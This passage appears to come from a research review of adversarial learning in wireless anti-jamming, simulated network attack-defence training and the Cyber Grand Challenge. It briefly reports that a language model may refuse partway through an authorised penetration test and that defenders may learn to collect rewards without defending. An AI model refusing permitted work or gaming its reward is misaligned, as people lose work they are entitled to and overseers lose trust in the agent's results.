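of its messages. With L = 50, it loses 1% if the jammer moves every 1,000 rounds and 10% if the jammer moves every 100. If the jammer moves every 50 rounds or sooner, the radio never gets to use what it has learned. It may even do worse than random choice if it acts on outdated knowledge. A jammer that moves onto the radio's supposedly safe channel blocks everything until the radio notices.

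### Who moves first, and how one round affects the next

In leader-follower games, or Stackelberg games, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and chooses a best response. The leader therefore has to choose its strategy by anticipating that response. In the ten-channel game, a radio that leads by committing to one channel gets nothing through. If it commits instead to picking a channel at random each time, with equal odds, it still gets 80% through.

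An RIS is a panel that redirects radio signals, and an active RIS also amplifies them. *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications* (2025) models a game in which the radio leads by moving first and the jammer follows. The game has an equilibrium because the jammer has a single best response to anything the radio does. *Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS* (2026) keeps this order but gives the radio uncertain information and the jammer perfect information, so its estimate of what the radio can achieve is cautious. Modellers can also reverse the order. Jia, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks*, describe a game in which the jammer leads and several radios follow.

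A Markov game lets each round affect the next. The game is always in some state, such as a record of recent activity on every channel. Both players choose at the same time, and their choices determine their rewards and the odds of moving to each possible next state. Each player tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is its reward in the first round, r₂ its reward in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A player with a γ close to 1 will accept a worse result now for a better position later. For example, a radio might avoid a good channel if using it would draw the jammer there.

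Many simulations leave out this effect by treating the jammer as part of the environment. Jia and colleagues explain that accurate information about a jammer is often hard to get. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) criticise treating the jammer this way in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*. If the jammer's next move doesn't depend on what the radio does, the radio gains nothing from planning ahead. They argue that radios trained this way fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts to them.

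### How a radio learns

Q-learning is a common form of reinforcement learning that needs no model of the opponent. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. After each round, it moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state),

where r is the reward it has just received. With α = 0.1, the value that Sagduyu and colleagues use, an experience loses half its weight after about seven further updates to the same estimate. A larger α lets the program forget an opponent's old behaviour sooner, but it also makes the program more sensitive to chance results.

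Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, which becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Two-dimensional Anti-jamming Mobile Communication Based on Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning slowed as the number of channels and signal levels grew, so they used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Their jammers all followed preset rules, either choosing channels at random, sweeping across them in order or reacting to transmissions.

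### Learning against a jammer with fixed rules

Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a radio facing a reactive jammer, which listens for transmissions and follows set rules about when and where to jam. In the basic version, the radio learned only from whether the jammer had hit its last transmission. The simulation ran for 20,000 episodes of 200 time steps each, and the jammer changed position every 5,000 episodes.

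When a change made the radio easier for the jammer to detect, jamming rose sharply and the radio's reward dropped, but the radio recovered within a small number of episodes. In a version with two channels, the learning radio earned a total reward of about 43,700, compared with about 22,200 for a radio that used fixed transmission settings and changed channel periodically. Each 5,000-episode period contained a million time steps, so the learning radio had plenty of time to benefit from what it learned. The experiment is good evidence that a radio can recover from occasional changes, but it didn't test a jammer that changes constantly.

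*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a simulated radar takes to learn to counter a jammer. The radar sends pulses and listens for their echoes, which the jammer tries to drown out. One version of the radar used deep Q-learning. Another used an opponent model, which is an estimate of how the other side chooses its moves. The table gives the approximate number of pulses each version needed before it consistently reached a target signal quality.

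| Jammer's behaviour | Radar with an opponent model | Radar with deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same odds in every round | 8 | 40,000 |
| Fixed rule that depends on the last two rounds | 1,200 | 200,000 |
| Rule that depends on the last two rounds and on chance | 2,200 | 1.2 million |

The simulated radar sent 1,000 pulses per second, so learning the hardest rule took about two seconds with an opponent model and 20 minutes with deep Q-learning. If the jammer switched to a new rule of this kind every minute, only the radar with the opponent model would have time to learn each one. The simulations didn't test this, because the jammers never changed their rules.

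### When the jammer learns too

An anti-jamming method that works well against a simple jammer may fail against one that learns. In *A hidden anti-jamming method based on deep reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) simulated ten channels and a jammer that could block one at a time. They compared a follower jammer, which chases the radio from channel to channel, with a jammer that used Q-learning. The table shows how often each jammed the radio.

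| Radio's method | Follower jammer | Learning jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional frequency hopping | 8.7% | 76.8% |
| Adaptive frequency hopping | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Learning to avoid jamming | 1.1% | 23.4% |
| Learning to avoid jamming and to hide | 0.9% | 8.7% |

If the radio had chosen its channels at random, any jammer would have hit it about 10% of the time. With conventional hopping, the follower hit it slightly less often than that, but the learning jammer hit it more than three-quarters of the time, so the hopping pattern must have been predictable, like the radio's favourite channel in the textbook game. Adaptive hopping did better than conventional hopping against the learning jammer but worse against the follower, so a test against only one jammer would have picked the wrong method for the other.

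Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let both sides retrain in response to each other. Their radio had 16 channels, only some of which were usable at any moment, and without jamming it found a usable one about 95% of the time. They designed the jammer to account for how quickly the radio could adapt. To counter it, they gave the radio defences that varied its behaviour, so that the jammer had no single policy to learn, and they report significant improvements in the radio's accuracy.

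Learning on both sides can also stop a program from settling on a strategy. Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, simulated a radar and a jammer over four pulses and three frequencies. Even this small game can unfold in about 332 million ways. Both sides used the same learning method, and the researchers measured how far their strategies were from an equilibrium. Deep Q-learning didn't always converge. A method developed for games such as poker came closer to equilibrium in less time. It favours the actions that a player would have gained most from choosing more often in the past.

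Yet deep Q-learning did best in two of four tests against opponents whose behaviour the researchers had restricted. It assumes that the opponent is a stable part of the environment, which helps when that is true but causes problems when the opponent is also learning.

Some studies describe their two sides as evolving together but test only part of that process. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026) built a jammer that learns to disrupt a radio without alerting it, and a detector that adapts during use to types of jamming it has never seen. The detector caught 86% to 92% of the jamming, compared with 68% to 76% for an earlier method. The researchers trained three jamming policies and treated each as one strategy for the detector to discover. They didn't run repeated rounds in which each side retrained against the other's latest version, so the results can't show whether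 the detector's lead would last.

### Learning faster than the opponent changes

In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) varied the opponent's speed directly. Their radio had ten channels and faced two jammers at once. One swept across the channels in a fixed pattern, and the other used deep reinforcement learning to choose three neighbouring channels to block. The radio combined deep Q-learning with a forecast of how much signal each channel was about to carry.

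When the learning jammer kept its policy fixed, the radio's throughput (the amount of data it delivers) reached about 95% of its maximum. When the jammer updated its policy as often as the radio did, throughput fell to about 70%. Zhang and colleagues explain that both parts of the radio's program had more trouble learning the jammer's policy when it kept changing.

The radio probably gained from learning, even against the fastest jammer. In a separate test, a radio that hopped in a pseudo-random sequence achieved about 65% against fixed-pattern jamming alone. A second jammer that independently blocked three channels in ten would reduce this to roughly 45%. One likely reason for any advantage from learning is that the sweeping jammer stayed predictable however fast the other jammer learned.

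In the study's main comparison, the jammer updated its policy a tenth as often as the radio, and the radio's throughput was about 10% higher than with a method designed to find the equilibrium. When one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side can beat its equilibrium score against an opponent that plays perfectly, so the extra 10% must come from either mistakes by the jammer or a poor approximation of the equilibrium. Each result is the average of only five runs, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

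Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, give a mathematical version of the same race. They consider a player that never sees its opponent's actions. Their benchmark is the equilibrium score in a game where the opponent can use only the policies it actually used. They prove a limit on how far the player's total score can fall below this benchmark over K episodes. If constants and slowly growing factors are left aside, the limit is the smaller of

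√K + (C × K)^(1/3) and √(L × K).

L is the number of times the opponent switches policy, and C measures how much its policies vary. Dividing the second expression by K gives an average shortfall per episode of √(L/K), which depends only on K/L, the average number of episodes between switches. If the opponent switches 100 times as often, this limit becomes ten times larger.

The first expression matters when the opponent switches often between similar policies, because C can be small even though L is large. To reduce the guaranteed average shortfall to a tenth, a player needs 100 times as many episodes against an opponent that never changes, and 1,000 times as many in the worst case. These guarantees are upper limits on the shortfall, so an actual player may do much better. The researchers leave open whether a better method could improve the worst-case guarantee.

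### Opponent models, hiding and deception

An opponent model can speed up learning because it leaves the program less to learn. The radar in Liu, Pu and colleagues' simulation counted how often the jammer had made each move after each recent sequence of moves. It then chose its frequencies based on what the jammer was likely to do next.

The benefit shrinks if the jammer's behaviour depends on a longer history. Liu, Pu and colleagues prove that the radar's total shortfall over N rounds is at most roughly proportional to √(N × H), where H is the number of different histories the jammer might respond to. The average shortfall per round is therefore at most roughly proportional to √(H/N), so the guarantee is useful only when there are many more rounds than histories. Each extra round in the jammer's memory multiplies H by the number of ways a round can go. The proof also assumes that the jammer's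 rule stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues object that many opponent models require a list of the jammer's possible moves, and sometimes a record of what it did in every round. Their radio forecasts only the signal level on each channel, which it can measure. In their simulation, the radio performed about as well as an opponent-modelling method and trained in up to 70% fewer episodes than standard deep reinforcement learning.

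A radio can also make itself harder to model. Wang, Liu and colleagues' "hiding" method rewarded the radio both for communicating well and for making moves that correlated little with the jammer's. If their moves are unrelated, the jammer probably isn't sensing the radio well enough to learn from it. Against the learning jammer, hiding reduced the chance of jamming from 23.4% to 8.7%.

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (2018) presents a transmitter that sometimes takes a wrong action on purpose to mislead a jammer that is learning from it. These deliberate mistakes reduce the transmitter's own throughput, so it monitors that throughput to adjust how often it makes them.

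Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*, propose luring the jammer onto a channel that the users are willing to sacrifice. They calculate that a single user with three channels can deliver more than half the signal power it could without a jammer, and that this share rises with more users and channels. But their jammer always follows the same rule. A jammer that learned from its results might eventually ignore the decoy channel, and the power used on it would then be wasted.

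### What the simulations leave out

Simulated radios often sense their surroundings better than real ones can. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the receiver can sense the whole band, and the jammer always finds out whether a transmission succeeded. Sagduyu and colleagues' results suggest that such assumptions affect performance. Their two-channel radio earned about 10% less when it could observe only total received power than when it had clear information on whether the jammer had attacked.

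In the simplest version of the simulation, the jammer's sensing errors also hurt the learning radio, which earned about 14% less against the jammer with the noisiest sensing than against one with perfect sensing. The random errors probably made the jammer's behaviour harder to predict.

These models also commonly omit delay. Zhang and colleagues assume that the radio's and the learning jammer's time slots align perfectly, and that the receiver tells the transmitter which channel to use over a separate, reliable link. Their radio can change channel every 10 milliseconds and updates its neural network each time. A real radio would have to sense, calculate and coordinate within that interval. Liu, Pu and colleagues treat the jammer's response as immediate, which favours the jammer. Aissou and colleagues also favour the jammer by assuming ideal hardware that lets it transmit and listen on the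 same channel without hearing its own signal. Because some simplifications help the radio and others help the jammer, it is unclear which side they favour overall.

The researchers who design a simulated radio also choose its opponent. Pourranjbar and colleagues criticize some earlier studies for using jammers whose behaviour a radio could easily work out, and others for assuming full knowledge of the environment. A jammer that learns is a harder test, but it still uses one particular algorithm and a limited set of moves. Zhang and colleagues took their jammer's learning settings from an earlier study, so a better-designed jammer might push the radio's throughput below 70%.

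Researchers can reply that these simplifications isolate the learning dynamics. Li and colleagues give a version of this argument, saying that a radar and a jammer can each work out the other's frequency from the signal they receive, so the contest can be "abstracted" into a game of choosing frequencies. Simulation also allows controlled comparisons. Zhang and colleagues could change how often the jammer updated its policy while keeping everything else the same, which would be very hard with a real opponent.

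This is a good defence of the general finding that a radio does worse when its opponent changes faster, which the textbook game and Liu, Luo and colleagues' proof also support. It defends the particular numbers less well, because delays and sensing errors would lengthen the time a real radio needs to learn. A jammer might therefore outpace it at a much lower rate of change than in simulation. Finding that rate would take trials with real equipment in which experimenters vary how fast the jammer adapts.

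## Simulated computer networks where attacker and defender train together

The simulated radios chose among ten or sixteen channels, whereas a program defending a small simulated computer network may have to choose among 145 actions at every step, usually without knowing which machines the attacker controls. Researchers can still run the contest many thousands of times, but they have to make far more decisions about the network, the scoring and the opponent, and any of these can distort the result.

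### What each side sees, does and earns

CybORG is a simulator in which programs learn to attack or defend a network. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions for automated defenders. The network in CAGE 2 has 13 machines in three parts, for ordinary users, company servers and operations. The attacker starts on a user's machine and tries to disrupt a critical service on a server in the operations part. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, set out the two roles in a version where both sides can learn:

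| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees** | Its first machine, then whatever it discovers | Basic facts about every machine, plus the files, processes and connections that its monitoring finds |
| **Does** | Looks for machines and services, exploits them, gains full control, disrupts the critical server | Analyses machines, sets up decoys, removes malicious programs, restores machines to a safe state |
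| **Earns** | A point for each point the defender loses to its attacks | Loses points when the attacker holds machines or disrupts the server, and for each restoration |

CAGE 4 is larger, with five defenders guarding different zones while simulated users try to work. Hemberg and colleagues explain that the defenders lose points when a user can't work, even if a defender caused the problem by blocking traffic. They usually lose 1 point for a failed task, but they lose 10 in a zone with an active mission. Actions take different lengths of time, and each program has to finish one before it starts another.

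In NetSecGame, a separate simulator, the attacker scans a company network, finds and exploits services, and copies data out. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) describes how researchers set the firewall rules, goals and rewards in configuration files. Two studies that use it may therefore score different things. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) gave the attacker 25 steps and found that an attacker acting at random won only 0.2% of games.

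### Training against a fixed attacker

Most of these simulators pit a learning defender against an attacker that follows set rules. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used a faster version of CAGE 2 with an attacker that takes the shortest route to the critical server. They trained 25 defenders with each of several reward schemes and tested each defender in 1,000 games of 100 steps. They counted every machine that the attacker held at any point during a step, because a defender that restored a machine before the step ended would otherwise appear never to have lost it.

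With the standard CAGE 2 rewards, the attacker held 1.41 machines on average. A much simpler scheme gave the defender a point only when no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the users' part of the network. With this scheme, the average fell to 1.29, and the attacker gained full control of company servers 1.3 times per game instead of 21.8.

The CAGE 2 results from Bates and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that simple rewards produce better and less risky defenders. The attacker disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per game under the simple scheme, compared with 0.03 under the standard rewards. In the worst 5% of tests, it held 3.11 machines under the simple scheme and 2.02 under the standard one. An organisation that cared mainly about the critical server would prefer the standard rewards. The case for simple rewards is stronger in Yawning Titan,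 a more abstract simulator, where the attacker held an average of 2.0 machines under the best simple scheme and 6.2 under the complex one.

The order of moves also affected defenders' losses. In a 50-machine Yawning Titan network, defenders trained with the best simple scheme lost an average of 0.9 machines when the attacker always moved first in each step. They lost an average of 18 when the order varied, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. The best of the 25 defenders still lost only 0.94, so a good defence was possible, but many training runs did not produce one.

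A defender that does well against an attacker following one set of rules may do badly against an attacker following another. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, altered the standard CAGE 4 attacker so that it took over machines faster and concentrated on disrupting services. They tested it against KEEP and H-MARL, the two CAGE 4 defenders with publicly released code and trained models. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. Part of this sixfold increase occurs because the altered attacker spends more of its time on the actions that make defenders lose points, so each lost machine would add more to the loss even if the defenders responded just as well.

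### Giving the attacker new actions, then retraining the defender

In alternating training, one side learns while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Potteiger and colleagues did this for one round in CAGE 2. They began with two strong defenders, a version of KEEP and CardiffUni, which won the CAGE 2 competition. Both had trained against two rule-following attackers, one that heads straight for the critical server and one that takes over every machine on the way. Neither attacker ever disrupted the server.

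The researchers then trained new attackers against each defender. Some had only the original actions. Others could also flood a machine with traffic, use an exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%, or both. Finally, they retrained KEEP against the attackers that had learned to beat it. CardiffUni's design didn't allow this retraining. The table gives the share of steps in which the trained attacker disrupted the server.

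| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| With the stealthy exploit | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| With both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

CardiffUni failed against a third attacker even without the new actions, probably because it consists of one policy for each of the two known attackers and a rule for choosing between them. KEEP had learned a defense that kept working until the attacker's abilities changed.

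The attackers trained by Potteiger and colleagues did much better when they earned rewards for each stage of progress towards the server, as they did for the figures in the table. When trained with the game's own points instead, they disrupted the server in at most 24% of steps against CardiffUni and 15% against KEEP. A defender can therefore look robust just because its opponent learned badly, and this caveat applies to any claim that joint training has made a defender safe.

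The retrained KEEP faced only attackers it had trained against, and nobody trained a new attacker to beat it. The experiment is good evidence that a defender can catch up with a known opponent, but it doesn't show whether the next attacker would do as much damage as the last.

### Evolving populations on both sides

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of programs, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the better ones. If attackers and defenders both evolve, each program's score depends on the other side's current population. Hemberg and colleagues evolved both sides in CAGE 4, using ten attacking and ten defending controllers. Every attacker played every defender in each generation, which made 100 pairings, and the process ran for at least 20 generations.

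Some controllers were tables giving the probability of each action. Others were short programs made of "if" statements. In one version, a language model's rewrites replaced random changes to these programs. About 92% of the rewrites by GPT-3.5, an old model, were valid. Hemberg and colleagues got sensible changes only after they told the model to act as a cybersecurity expert.

In this study, a side that evolved alone reached higher scores, while scores fluctuated when both sides evolved. The higher scores don't mean that evolving alone produced more skilful programs. The fixed attacker was hardly a test, since the defenders that evolved alone always found a perfect score against it, apparently from their random starting programs. When both sides evolved, a champion's score could fall from one generation to the next because its opponents had changed, even though its own program stayed the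 same.

The fluctuations might be cycling, or both sides might have been improving. Testing late defenders against early attackers could have helped settle this, but the researchers acknowledge that they ran no tests outside the training populations.

### Does a defender forget old attackers?

Potteiger and colleagues tested their retrained defender, KEEP, against two old attackers, and it lost more points to both after retraining. Against the attacker that heads straight for the server, KEEP lost 14.9 points per game before retraining and between 17.8 and 24.9 afterwards, depending on which new attacker it had trained against. Against the attacker that takes over everything, it lost 16.8 before and between 18.8 and 21.7 afterwards. Neither old attacker ever disrupted the server.

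The researchers call this decline marginal. In the worst case, retraining raised KEEP's loss to an old attacker by two-thirds, but it also cut KEEP's loss to the stealthy attacker from 757.5 points to 55.2. Retraining is therefore worthwhile unless the old attackers are far more common than the stealthy one.

Potteiger and colleagues also helped KEEP retain its old skills by keeping both old attackers in its training while it learned to beat the new one. The result shows that a defender can keep its old skills with little loss if it continues to practise them. The researchers didn't train a second copy against the new attacker alone, so it is unknown how much KEEP would have forgotten without this practice. The Core War experiments did include that kind of comparison, and programs that trained against several past winners cycled much less than programs that faced only the latest one.

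*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes the double-oracle method, in which attacker and defender each keep a pool of strategies. The method calculates an equilibrium of the game limited to those pools, then trains each side's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to that side's pool. This repeats until neither side can find a better strategy.

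Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each start with a pool of moves that contains only rock. The best response to rock is paper, so each player adds it. With only rock and paper available, both should always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors, so they add scissors too. Once the pools hold all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No other move does better against that mix, so the process stops. If the players instead discarded each old move when they learned a new one, they would keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

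The method reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact. Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a simulated network, so researchers approximate one with reinforcement learning and lose the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. *PoolFlip* (2025) uses this approach in a security game and reports that its defenders respond successfully to an extended set of evolving attackers.

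Pools of strategies take a lot of computation because researchers need a score for every attacker against every defender. Ten strategies on each side make 100 pairings and thirty make 900, and each pairing takes many runs of the simulator. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce the number of runs by simulating mainly the pairings likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest from earlier results. They judge an equilibrium by its exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching to another strategy in its pool. On two network simulators, their method found the least exploitable equilibria when simulator runs were most limited.

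A low exploitability score of this kind covers only strategies that somebody has already found. Before Potteiger and colleagues gave their attackers a stealthy exploit, tests against a pool of CAGE 2 attackers would not have shown what the exploit could do to KEEP.

### Flawed scores and unrealistic networks

Rice and colleagues audited CAGE 4 to measure how much a human supervisor adds to a learned defender, but first had to work out what the score meant. The simulator deducts one point each time the defenders order a machine restored, although the reward tables in the challenge's instructions don't list this penalty. The penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's usual loss and accounts for about 40 of the 51 points that separate KEEP from H-MARL, so most of H-MARL's lead comes from ordering fewer restorations.

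If a defender gives an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator drops the order without an error message but still deducts the penalty for a restoration. KEEP and H-MARL both include a check that prevents this. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell by 146 points per game, although it carried out the same actions on the network.

Chance also affects the rankings. Two identical copies of a defender could differ by up to 14.9 points when tested on the same 100 games, while the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. Training adds more variation, and three defenders trained from scratch with a repaired version of KEEP's training program scored between −190 and −317. A study comparing joint training with fixed training would need many runs of each before a 50-point difference was good evidence that one method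 was better.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collected similar complaints from a workshop of 25 specialists. Participants objected to "magic" observations that no real monitoring tool can reliably supply, such as a signal that tells the defender whether a machine is compromised. They also warned that a defender may learn to collect rewards without defending the network, and that simulations in which agents take turns are a poor model of attackers and users who all act at once.

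Hicks and colleagues recommend that attackers and defenders evolve together where feasible, because defenders trained against fixed attackers tend to be brittle. They acknowledge that this is difficult, since each side has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of programs. Joint training also can't repair a faulty simulator, and may make matters worse if both sides learn to exploit the fault.

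### From simulation to working networks

Even moving a program from one simulator to another is hard. Saika and colleagues trained attackers in a simulator called CyberWheel and ran them in NetSecGame without retraining. An attacker that won 99.1% of games in CyberWheel won 47.4% in NetSecGame when hand-written rules translated both games into common stages of an attack. Without those rules, the transferred attacker won 13.5%.

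The researchers then added a neural network that learned to make observations from the two simulators look alike. With it, the attacker won 60.5% of games in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. The researchers present this smaller drop as evidence of better transfer, but the attacker did worse in CyberWheel than before and no better in NetSecGame. The neural network was much more useful with CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. The attacker won all 20 test games there with the neural network and none without it.

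Emulation is closer to reality than simulation because it runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines. Saika and colleagues found that their transferred attackers and an attacker run on an emulated network used a similar mix of actions. Similar actions don't guarantee a successful attack, though. The researchers describe direct emulation as an open challenge.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested simulation-trained defenders on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines hosted by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated tool attacked for two hours at a time while simulated users sent emails and opened files. The defenders could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The table gives the average total penalty for the attack and the defender's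 disruption when users were active. Lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker on the fastest route | Attacker that explores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rules | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with some false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker on the fastest route, every automated defender did more harm than good. The defender trained on accurate alerts was very effective at stopping the attack, but it shut down so many machines in response to false alarms that it led to over four times as much harm as doing nothing. Adding errors to the simulated alerts during training more than halved this harm, but the simulation's false-alert rate was still only 1%, compared with about 3.3% on the range when users were active.

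The ranking depends on how the researchers priced lost data and lost service. If attack costs had been roughly 30% higher, an automated defender would have become worthwhile against the fastest-route attacker too. The human results come from only five people, though their lead over the automated defenders is large.

Hicks and colleagues also mention a British defence research programme that moved a defender from a simulator to a real system, with some success but a great deal of engineering work. The attacker in the Swedish trial ran in two preset configurations, so the trial tested transfer without the two sides adapting to each other. Two programs trained against each other might transfer less well, since each could come to rely on behaviour that its opponent shows only in the simulator.

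### Language models in place of trained programs

A language model has some knowledge of networks from its training and can work from a written description of a new one, so it may not need retraining for each simulator. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that in the 2023 study that introduced NetSecGame, language-model agents with no additional training did as well as or better than extensively trained agents. Language models have improved greatly since then. Saika and colleagues still prefer reinforcement learning for attackers, because a language model may carry out several steps of an authorised test and then refuse to continue.

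Language models are also taking over work on the defending side. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) used a team of language-model agents on emulated networks with real firewall, switch and router software. One agent proposed a defence, another wrote the commands and a third criticised them. The researchers then replayed the original attack to see whether it got less far, and checked that the network still worked. Across 1,782 attempts, 46.7% of the defences passed both tests, compared with 10.7% when a single agent using the same model did everything. The researchers didn't compare the team with a reinforcement-learning defender, partly because such defenders usually choose from a short list of abstract actions and can't write commands for real equipment.

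Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) includes a CAGE 4 team of one language model and four copies of KEEP. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model guides a reinforcement-learning defender during the defender's training.

Frydman and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers that change their plans in response to a defence. Replaying an identical attack let them attribute any improvement to the new defence. They also added successful defences one after another. The first four together blocked 52% of the attack's steps, and further defences added little. An attacker that could replan might get around some of these defences.

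## The Cyber Grand Challenge: machines that attacked and patched against each other

In the simulated networks, one program attacked and another defended, and researchers often held one of them fixed. At the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines had to attack each other and defend themselves at the same time. DARPA published the machines' submissions and the score of every round, so outsiders could calculate how other strategies might have done. The 2016 record is more useful because teams didn't attack each other in DARPA's successor contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025.

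### Seven machines, 82 programs and no human help

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. More than 100 teams set out to build one for the contest, and seven reached the final. DARPA awarded the top three $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016). According to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), the finalists included the defence contractor Raytheon and a two-person team from the University of Idaho. Brumley is the chief executive of ForAllSecure, which built the winning system, Mayhem.

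Each system ran on its own rack of 64 servers with no connection to the outside world, and a robotic arm carried discs of data out to the organisers. Play lasted a little over nine hours, according to the timestamps in DARPA's archive. There were 96 rounds, though some accounts list 95, probably because the numbering starts at zero.

The organisers had written 82 programs for the final. Each provided a small network service and contained at least one deliberate vulnerability. Every system had to keep its own copy of each service running. About 15 services were in play at a time, and each stayed for an average of 17 rounds.

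The programs were much simpler than most real software. They ran on a special operating system with only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system, whereas Linux has more than 300. According to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the system that came third, this simplification spared the teams a great deal of tedious engineering.

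In each round, a system could send exploits to particular rivals, replace its own copy of a program with a patched one, or install a filter to block suspicious network traffic. A successful exploit had to take control of the program or read secret data; crashing the program wasn't enough. Each system could see most of the traffic reaching its services, any crashes, the results of its own attacks and everyone's total score. It could also download its rivals' patches and filter rules, which the organisers published so that nobody could rely on a patch that worked only while it was secret.

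### How the score worked

A system's score for one program in one round was

availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped design the contest, explain the three factors:

| Factor | Range | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Whether the service still worked properly, and how much the patch or filter slowed or enlarged it |
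| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round, otherwise 1 |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system exploited through that program |

For example, a system with a sound service and an exploit that worked against two of its six rivals earned 1 × 2 × 1.33 × 100, or about 267 points out of a maximum of 400.

When a system replaced a program, its availability for that program fell to zero for one round. Its rivals could use that round to inspect the new version for remaining flaws. Price and colleagues intended this rule to represent the cost of downtime in real organisations and to discourage teams from constantly replacing programs. Because the three factors were multiplied, the system also earned nothing that round for attacking through that program.

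### What a patch cost

Excluding attack points, a service earned 200 points in a round if it worked and was not exploited, 100 if it was exploited, and none if it was replaced. The table compares the total earned by leaving a service alone after a rival starts exploiting it with the total earned by installing a perfect patch, assuming the rival continues for as long as it can.

| Rounds since the replacement began | Leave it alone | Replace it |
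|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 |

The patch breaks even one round after the downtime and gains 100 points in every later round. But if no rival would have exploited the service, the system loses 200 points by patching and never recovers them.

Whether to patch in advance therefore depends on p, the chance that a rival will exploit a given program, and on k, the number of rounds a system loses to an attack before its patch begins to go in. Patching in advance costs 200 points for every program. Waiting costs 200 + 100k points, but only for the programs that rivals exploit. Waiting is cheaper on average if

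p × (200 + 100k) < 200, or p < 2 / (2 + k).

A system that loses one round before patching should wait if p is below 67%, and a system that loses two should wait if p is below 50%. Price and colleagues report that competitors proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, or 24%. At that rate, waiting was the better choice unless a system lost more than six rounds before patching.

To respond to an attack, a system first had to detect it, which was hard. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes Mechanical Phish, the system the team built at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The team considered patching only in response to attacks, but a crash didn't reliably indicate a successful exploit, and replaying the incoming traffic to check was also difficult.

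They decided to patch everything instead, because they expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs. At that rate, the formula supports patching in advance, even for a system that would lose only one round by waiting. But their forecast was wrong. They had based it partly on the share of programs that competitors crashed in the qualifying round, where a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability. The final required working exploits, which are harder to build. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because of faults in its software.

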